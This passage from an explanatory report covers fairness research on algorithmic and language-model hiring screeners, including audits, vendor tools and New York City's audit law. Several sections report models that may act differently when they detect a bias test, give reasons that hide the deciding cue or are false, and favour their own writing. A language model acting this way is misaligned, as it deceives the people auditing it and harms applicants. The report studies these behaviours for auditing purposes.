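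Many of them were people the company tended to overlook, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants with no referral or experience. The model also led the company to hire more women and racial minorities. As the theory predicts, the largest gains came from applicants whom screeners had usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

The random draw makes hidden differences between applicants an unlikely explanation for these results. But by the figures above, the override led to only about 120 extra interviews, 44 offers and 39 hires, so the productivity finding depends on about 40 people. Cowgill's 2020 draft is also unfinished, with placeholders for some of the comparisons. The override could add interviews but could not turn away anyone the screeners wanted, so the trial did not test what would happen if the model replaced the screeners.

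Cowgill also found that the model's weights often had the opposite sign to its effects on different kinds of applicant. A model can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalise inexperience more.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Cowgill's company learned about unusual applicants only because its screeners were inconsistent. A firm can also set out to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a model that ranks applicants by the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data. In simplified form, the score is

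score = p + k·u

where p is the predicted chance that the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, u is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k sets the size of the bonus. A conventional model ranks by p alone.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 people with one kind of background and hired 30% of them, but has interviewed only ten with another kind and hired two. The standard errors are about 2 and 13 percentage points. A conventional model always ranks the first kind higher, at 30% against 20%, so the firm never finds out whether the second rate was bad luck. Adding two standard errors (k = 2) gives scores of 35% and 45%, so the firm interviews more of the second kind. If it has interviewed 40 of them and is still hiring only 20%, their score falls to 33% and the first kind ranks higher again. If the rate turns out to be 40%, the firm has found a better source of recruits.

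Li and colleagues applied both approaches to 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 firm between 2016 and 2019. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Impact ratio | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
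| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 (for Black and Hispanic applicants) | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 0.29 (for Black and Hispanic applicants) | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 0.47 (for everyone else) | 27% |

The impact ratios follow from the shares in the table, assuming Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants throughout, as they did overall.

The exploring model did better than the recruiters on both hiring and diversity, which suggests that the firm had been well short of its Pareto frontier. A firm that already uses a conventional model faces a trade-off, because the bonus would lower the share of interviewees it hires from 32% to 27%. The firm would accept part of that loss in exchange for information, which is useful only if it keeps recruiting. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' prospects over time, exploring models learned about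 those changes more effectively.

The bonus has no diversity term, so it can favour a group past the point of equal interview rates. The ratio of 0.47 means everyone else would get interviews at less than half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. The main version of the model also uses race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which would be legally risky in the United States. A version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

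Exploration does not correct a biased target, because the model learns from the firm's own hiring decisions. If interviewers underrate a group, the model will send them some applicants from that group, record few hires and then select fewer applicants from it, just as it does with a group that really is weaker.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

Most of the applicants the models chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how those applicants would have done.

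The simplest approach was to look only at people who were interviewed. Among them, the firm hired far more of those with high scores from either model. It was no more likely to hire the people whom recruiters favoured most, and may even have been less likely. However, this comparison would miss any value recruiters added earlier by weeding out the worst applicants.

The percentages in the table come from a second method, inverse propensity weighting, which uses each interviewed applicant to represent similar people who had no interview:

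estimated hiring rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

N is the number of applicants the model would choose, and the sum covers those of them whom recruiters interviewed. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the firm hired the person and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with that application. If that chance is one in 20, each person interviewed counts 20 times.

This works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues find that plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standardised online form. Recruiters did see some details that the data omit, such as the name of an applicant's university rather than just its rank. The method is also less reliable for the types of applicants recruiters seldom chose. At the firm's overall rates, recruiters would have interviewed roughly 400 Black and Hispanic applicants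 over the whole period and hired about 20, so a few heavily weighted people could change the estimate for that group substantially.

The third method uses the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners could spot talent that the data do not show, the applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient screener but not from a strict one. Those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is the most convincing of the three estimates, but it does not cover applicants whom every screener would reject.

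Li and colleagues' conventional model cut minority interviews by more than half, whereas Cowgill's model, which also had no bonus for uncertainty, increased minority hiring. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study may have been too consistent for a model to learn from their exceptions. Study design could also account for much of the gap, since Cowgill's model only added people to the screeners' list, while Li and colleagues' model replaced the list entirely.

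### Shortlists that the manager undoes

Interviewing more candidates from an under-represented group may change little if the hiring manager then rejects them. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the manager is not prejudiced.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women of equal ability apply for a job, and an algorithm shortlists the ten highest-scoring people of each sex. The shortlist contains the top seventh of the men and the top third of the women. If scores are normally distributed, the shortlisted men average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean and the shortlisted women 1.09. If the manager judges candidates exactly as the algorithm does and hires the best few, requiring equal numbers on the shortlist will not change who is hired. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the manager will hire equal numbers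 of men and women on average. At a correlation of 0.43, the manager will rate the shortlisted men about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the shortlisted women on average.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis found this average correlation in records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. They trained one model to imitate the firms' first screening and another to imitate managers' decisions after the first interview, then compared the two models' scores. For jobs where fewer than half of applicants were women, they calculated the effect of shortlisting equal numbers of women and men.

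| Type of job | Correlation between screening and manager | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after first interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis's figures suggest that the differences between types of job depend more on the applicant pool than on the correlation between screening and managers' assessments, although they attribute the differences mainly to the correlation. Finance and legal jobs attracted the same share of women and ended up almost level, even though screening and managers agreed much more closely in finance. Engineering did worst because few women applied.

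The argument about agreement still bears on what a screening model should predict. A model trained on managers' decisions gives managers information they would have learned anyway. If two ratings each correlate 0.5 with quality, their sum correlates 0.71 with quality when the ratings are uncorrelated, but only 0.53 when they correlate 0.8 with each other. Parasurama and Ipeirotis would therefore train a screening model on job performance and, where possible, limit the correlation between its scores and the manager's.

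They tested a simpler version, which they call complementary screening. It shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, chosen so that the manager is likely to rate the two groups about equally. In simulations, women made up a larger share of hires under this method than under any of the six others, including the plain equal shortlist, though apparently still less than half. Average quality fell only slightly.

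The data contained no performance records, so the researchers generated quality scores under various assumptions about how well the screen and the manager predict quality. The simulated managers also did not react to the new shortlists, though real managers might. The method can close the gap between the groups by shortlisting either women whom the manager will like more or men whom the manager will like less.

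US law is another obstacle. Parasurama and Ipeirotis contrast equal shortlists with hiring quotas, which are illegal. But an equal shortlist drawn from an unequal pool requires a lower cut-off for one sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs for men and women on employment tests. Complementary screening also uses each applicant's sex. An employer could avoid both problems by screening all applicants on something the manager does not measure.

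### Known bias, old records and random draws

The call centre could try each kind of study on its own hiring, and each would answer a different question.

The quickest of the three designs is to simulate a bias. The firm could take its managers' marks, lower those of women who work part-time by a known amount, retrain the model and see who drops off the shortlist. Because the firm knows the original marks, it can measure exactly how much damage the change does and how much of that damage a list of criteria prevents. Only this design has a known right answer, and only because the firm introduced the bias itself. The exercise cannot show whether the managers really do mark those women down, or whether their prejudice takes some other form.

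The firm could also reweight its old interviews, as Li and colleagues did, to compare dozens of scoring rules on real applicants within a few days. But if recruiters never interviewed anyone without a degree, no weighting can supply outcomes for those applicants.

To learn how rejected applicants would perform in the job, a firm could take 200 applicants whom its recruiters have rejected, interview half of them at random and hire those who pass. The firm would not have to assume anything about what the recruiters knew, but it would have to wait a year for the new recruits' performance marks and might end up with too few recruits to compare.

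The managers would also still be giving those marks. Random assignment makes the comparison between applicants fair, but the managers could still mark their work unfairly. Cowgill partly avoided this problem by counting lines of code, a crude measure of a programmer's work that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the programmer. For the call centre, the equivalent is how often a caller's problem stayed solved.

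## Altered-résumé tests of language models that screen applicants

The call centre could give its applications to a general-purpose language model instead of relying on its managers' marks. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a screener of this kind for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They gave a model the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, but no ratings of earlier applicants. They asked it for a summary, ratings of experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

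### A goal without a loss function for the job

The developer of a language model trains it to predict the next words in an enormous collection of documents, then adjusts it to give answers the developer considers desirable. Neither stage uses a loss function that measures how well someone does a particular job, such as teaching or handling calls. An employer who writes a prompt asking the model to screen applicants therefore relies on whatever the model has learned about good candidates.

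The instruction given to a model can be very short. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as "an HR hiring manager" and answer yes or no to a phone screen. The prompt included the candidate's profile and the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, but did not describe a good candidate, so both the construct and the weights came from the model.

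An employer can write a longer prompt that asks, for example, for patience to count twice as much as experience. But no penalty weight enforced that ratio during training, so the employer has to test how the model balances the two. Having the model score a list of expert criteria, as Isley and colleagues did, gives the employer more control.

A model can also apply preferences that nobody requested. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compares versions of the same résumé that express different attitudes to AI. Most models marked down the version that was cautious about AI, although it was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight, which many employers would value in an applicant.

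### What changing a name can detect

Social scientists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The same test works on a language model if the tester changes only a name or another cue and averages the gap in scores between the two versions, as in Isley and colleagues' audits.

For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with different answers affect the gap between groups. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs only the applicant with a typically White name got a yes, and in 443 only the one with a typically Black name did. The gap in yes rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

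Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of only 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

The two versions have the same qualifications, so a reliable gap shows that the cue changes how the model treats people. The test cannot detect a poor target that the model applies evenly. For example, there would be no gap if a model ranked applicants by the length of their résumés, or if it favoured people who stay late, as the call centre's managers did, regardless of the applicant's name.

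It also misses the subtler clues to group membership that remain after redaction. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar details from the 801 real applications they studied, the impact ratios hardly changed.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied candidates' qualifications rather than their names. In each pair of résumés, one candidate met one, two or three more of the requirements or preferences in a job advertisement. When the difference was a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 87 to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83 to 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50 to 59%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose. A test that changed only names could not have revealed these differences. However, the study judged answers against the advertisement,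 so a model could score perfectly even if the employer had asked for the wrong qualifications.

### Why the tests disagree about direction

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They tested eight models current in early 2024. Most of the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Other early tests found the opposite.

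Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the age of the models. In their test, GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names. The 13 later models showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black names, and most of those tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. They suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias and then improved, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

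The model's age cannot be the whole explanation. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. They gave it whole applications and asked for a summary and a rating, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and asked for one word. The results could differ because of the version or the task. Gao and colleagues' claim about older models is also based only on GPT-3.5.

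Adding company details to the prompt can create a gap between demographic groups in a model that otherwise appears fair. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias with simple prompts that included a warning against discrimination. The study then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of about 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

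The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the same résumé, a model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions were 1 to 2.8% higher on average, whichever model made them and whether it played the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

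Part of that gap came from wording, because the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and the male ones "decisive". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when playing the recruiter, but in only one when playing the expert. The results may differ from those for hiring because salary questions are about what employers pay, and employers pay men more on average. Hiring questions are about what the employer should do, and training against discrimination is more likely to affect those answers.

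The type of cue and the country may matter too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models generally ranked Chinese men highest, and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Some hobbies might suggest useful skills, but when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, all four models tested still favoured the Chinese version most often. Indirect cues alone do not explain the reversal, since Karvonen and Marks found that a link to a historically Black college helped applicants. Developers may have focused on American racial categories, though neither study tested this.

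### Smaller gaps in newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the study measured for race or gender.

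The models might have avoided bias because they detected the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them the purpose of a set of identical applications with different names, their answers usually described a check for bias. The models also ranked all applications in such sets equally, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the name changes among applications of varying quality and still found no racial gap in the hiring rankings.

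This is good evidence that gaps are small when the prompt is minimal, but Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair under similar prompts. The study doesn't show whether adding a company description would bring the gaps back in these newer models.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, v. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and White people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction u in which each pair differed most consistently. They then replaced v with

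v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the list points in that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Since u has length one, v′·u always equals b, so every applicant looks neutral on that measure.

The edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models tested, including gaps that came from college names. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer can make the edit only with access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial services generally do not provide. The edit removes only the information about race and gender, so it does not correct a poor target.

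### A preference for machine-written text

Applicants also use language models, which can introduce a bias unrelated to any demographic group. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between their own summary and the original. After adjustment for style and content, GPT-4o was 82 percentage points more likely to choose its own summary than the human one, which means it chose its own about 91% of the time.

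They also simulated shortlisting four candidates from ten résumés, five of which had summaries written by the model doing the screening. Candidates with these summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written ones, depending on the occupation.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. They tried telling the models to ignore who wrote the text and, separately, having each model vote with two very small models that showed little self-preference.

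| Model | Original bias (points) | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote worked better, but a panel with two very small models may also be worse at judging applicants. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, which suggests a more general preference for polished machine-written prose, so self-recognition is not the only possible explanation.

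In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and had nine of those models score the results out of ten. When the scoring models saw only the letters, the average score shifted by up to about half a point in either direction depending on which model wrote them. When they also saw the CV, the most favoured writer gained only 0.12 points, and no model favoured its own letters by more than 0.22 points. Measurable features, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did.

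Small differences can still keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small free model and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This lost about two of the stronger candidates their places, beyond the two or so who would have lost them through random variation in the scores. A screener that rewards letters for echoing the advertisement has a poor target, and a test that only swaps names would not detect this. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found in six tests of open models that a model good at identifying stronger candidates could still change its decisions when only the presentation changed.

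### Written reasons that omit the deciding cue

A language model's explanation of its decision may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from models with significant gaps between demographic groups and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and found that its written reasoning never acknowledged the cue.

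Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for cues that affect decisions. A language model suggested possible cues, and the researchers added or removed each one to see whether decisions changed. In hiring, they found shifts of about 3 to 5 points towards women in five of seven models, and towards Black-sounding names in five. They counted a cue as unmentioned if the model mentioned it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed, so some explanations did include it.

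One race-related cue appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. These counts include responses that dismissed the cue as irrelevant, and a mention does not establish that the cue affected the decision. Grok's hiring decisions also had racial gaps that seldom appeared in its stated reasons.

Models sometimes give false reasons for their choices. Castleman and colleagues saw models cite "better formatting" to justify choosing between equally qualified candidates whose résumés were formatted similarly. Asking models for reasons also does not reliably make their decisions fairer. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for reasons slightly widened the average gap between groups, with mixed results across models. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, it removed the racial gap under one prompt, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the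 top 10% of candidates.

An explanation can also be accurate about the applicant and still conceal the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example from lending, in which two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and wrote that good credit outweighed them in the other. A recruiter normally sees one version of an application and one explanation, so someone would have to change the cue and run the model again to find such an inconsistency.

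## Hiring tools in use: company documents, outcomes and audits

The altered-résumé tests mostly used screeners that researchers had set up themselves. Evidence about the tools employers use is scarcer, because vendors' models and employers' personnel records are private. Outsiders can study what companies publish, one large set of real recommendations, the audits New York City requires and the documents from a lawsuit.

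### What vendors disclosed in 2019

Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 19 vendors in April 2019. Eight of the vendors built assessments on a client's own data, and they generally let the client choose the target. A client might pick performance reviews, sales figures or how long people stayed, depending partly on what it had recorded. This division of work left neither vendor nor client clearly responsible for checking that the target measured good work.

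Other vendors scored applicants on traits such as grit or leadership and combined the scores into a measure of fit, using a formula tailored to the job. One vendor, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a video, and its sample profile came from a 30-second recording. These assessments rely on two proxies. The vendor has to check its measure of grit against another test of grit, and the employer has to assume that grit, measured this way, makes someone good at the job.

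Most of the websites did not make clear whether the vendor had validated its scores. Good & Co., which offered to help clients replicate their top performers, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire but no similar studies of the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit".

Fifteen of the vendors mentioned bias, and seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance. Those that made concrete claims focused on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics described their procedure in the most detail. An engineer trains a model and tests it for adverse impact. If the test finds adverse impact on a group, the engineer removes or gives less weight to the inputs most closely linked to membership of that group and tests again. Both companies reported that this could reduce adverse impact with little effect on accuracy. HireVue's researchers later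 found that adding a penalty to the loss function reduces accuracy less than removing inputs does.

Reporting scores as percentiles within each ethnic group would equalise selection rates and keep more of the information, because it leaves the order within each group intact. The US Employment Service used to do this with its General Aptitude Test Battery. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it.

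Under the federal guidelines, an employer has to show that a test is valid only if the test has adverse impact. If a vendor removes inputs until the test passes the four-fifths rule, its clients no longer have a legal reason to check the target, and Raghavan and colleagues observe that validation then becomes a business decision. The rule also fails to detect tests that work better for one group than for another. A test that ranked men by ability and women at random could select 20% of each, for an impact ratio of 1.0, and the employer would pass over most of the best women.

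These findings describe websites as they were in 2019. Since then, HireVue's staff have published their study of penalties, pymetrics has let outside researchers analyse its recommendations, and Workday, which sells recruiting software, has described some of its tools in court. None of these disclosures gives both the exact performance measure and evidence that it tracks good work, so outsiders still cannot judge the targets.

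### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's hiring tool comes from an October 2018 Reuters article based on interviews with people familiar with the project. A team began building programs in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the programs treated men and women differently when rating applicants for technical jobs. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Engineers made the programs neutral to those terms but could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters had looked at the programs' recommendations but never relied on them alone.

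The usual explanation is prejudice in Amazon's past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't require prejudice, which is that the inputs omitted something relevant to the job. Suppose a company hires 20% of applicants with a certain kind of experience and 4% of those without it, regardless of sex. If half of the men and 30% of the women have the experience, the company hires 12% of the men and 8.8% of the women. A model whose inputs omit the experience can improve its predictions by lowering the score of any résumé that mentions a women's club. It then underrates the women who have the experience, whose true chance of being hired is 20%. If engineers add the experience as an input, penalising the club no longer improves the model's predictions.

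A third possibility depends on what the programs predicted, which the Reuters article did not make clear. If they predicted which applicants Amazon hired, the shortage of women among applicants would not by itself produce a penalty, because a word that only women use is uninformative when men and women are equally likely to be hired. But if they measured how closely a résumé resembled those of past recruits, compared with résumés in general, mentioning a women's club would count against an applicant because few past recruits were women.

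Nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right without the company's data, and each requires a different fix. The programs need a new target if the hiring decisions were prejudiced, or a new input if experience was missing from the existing inputs. Under the third explanation, engineers should compare the applicants Amazon hired with those it rejected. Making the programs ignore particular words does not accomplish any of this.

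### A target made of current employees

The models that pymetrics built rely on a comparison like the one in the third explanation. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, altruism and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics also needs the game results of at least 50 people who currently do the job. It trains a model to tell these employees from random profiles in its database. If the two sets count equally in training, the best possible score is

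s(x) = e(x) / (e(x) + r(x))

where e(x) is how common a style of play x is among the chosen employees and r(x) is how common it is in the database. A score above 0.5 leads to a recommendation, and it means that the applicant's style is more common among the employees. If 30% of the employees play cautiously and 20% of the people in the database do, cautious play earns a score of 0.6.

Job performance affects this target only through the client's choice of employees. If the call centre had always hired cautious people, the model would favour caution, whether or not caution helps callers. Choosing only the best call handlers would only partly solve this, because the model would still compare them with the database and not with the worst call handlers. Any trait that all call handlers share would still set them apart from the database.

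*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the recommendations that these models made between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto its findings.

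On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The data do not show which applicants the employers interviewed or hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8% as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not read them all.

Pymetrics tried to remove gaps between groups from every model it built. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process had constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

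### How pooling hides a gap

Researchers at pymetrics had calculated impact ratios across all applications combined and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90.

The federal guidelines, however, apply to each job separately, and a pooled ratio can pass when every job fails. The figures in this example are invented:

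| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 160 of 400 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 70 of 100 (70%) | 196 of 400 (49%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 230 of 500 (46%) | 224 of 500 (45%) | 0.97 |

The pooled ratio is high because most Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also hide a gap by averaging a few unequal jobs with many equal ones. Conversely, if most Black applicants had applied for the analyst job, the pooled ratio could have been low even with equal treatment in both jobs.

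Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the four-fifths rule and a significance test to each position where enough applicants had reported their race. With hundreds of tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Group's applications that went to these positions |
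|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to about a tenth of the positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation.

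Adverse impact on Black applicants remained after correction in 17% of computing and mathematical positions but 3% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rare, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women as a group.

Some of these figures may be too high because Bommasani and colleagues compare each group with whichever group had the highest rate for that position, and the highest rate is partly due to chance. This effect is stronger for combined groups because there are more of them. However, about 60% of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too few people to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact.

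They do not explain why the company's correction failed for these positions. One possible reason is that a model can pass when tested on one group of people but fail on those who apply. Raghavan and colleagues warned, in general terms, that a claim of equal outcomes might hold for recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan but not for people without a high-school diploma seeking warehouse jobs in New York.

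The study does not measure job performance, so it cannot show whether the gaps reflect differences in how well people would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify opening an investigation without performance data. The employer could still defend the model as job-related, but would need evidence beyond how well it identifies current employees.

### The same games for every application

People who applied for several jobs through pymetrics were not assessed independently each time. The company stored their results and reused them for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. Forty-two models served more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model could receive the same score twice, although this seldom happened.

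Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people whom every model rejected with the share expected by chance. If position j recommends a fraction sⱼ of its applicants and the decisions are independent, the chance of rejection from all k positions is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21 (4%) received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only 0.02% would have received none, or less than one person. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found that more people were rejected by every position than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications. The evidence is stronger for people who applied to four positions, because that group had 35,712 people. About 10% of them received no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected from independent rejections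 at the 41.8% rate.

A small group of applicants with a high chance of rejection from every position is enough to produce such figures. If one person in 15 had a 95% chance of rejection from each position and everyone else had a 38% chance, the average rejection rate would still be 41.8%, and 4% of people would be rejected from all ten.

Whether this is a fault depends on how strong those applicants were. Ten accurate tests would also reject the same weak applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific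 to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had less reason to reject the same ones than they would with real applicants. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of sharing a vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

A poor target does more harm when employers share a vendor. If ten employers choose different poor targets, an applicant whom one of them underrates still has a fair chance with some of the others, but is more likely to fail with all ten if they use the same games and the same kind of target.

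To test whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also considered only jobs linked, through shared applicants, to those each person had applied for. Under this restriction, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

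### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish impact ratios. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the main duties. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, using selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

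The law does not require the auditor to check whether the tool's target is a good measure of job performance. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The required ratios do not cover age or disability.

For tools that produce a score, the city's rules define the scoring rate as the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. An employer that interviews only the top few applicants could have a much larger gap than the audit shows. For example, if two groups of equal size have average scores that differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, 55% of one and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. A cut-off that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group passes 6.3% of the other, a ratio of 0.63.

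An auditor may also use data that a vendor has collected from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to combine all of this data before calculating the ratios. A vendor with gaps like those at pymetrics could therefore pass the four-fifths rule in a published audit even though dozens of its models fail it. The researchers recommend calculating the ratios separately for each position.

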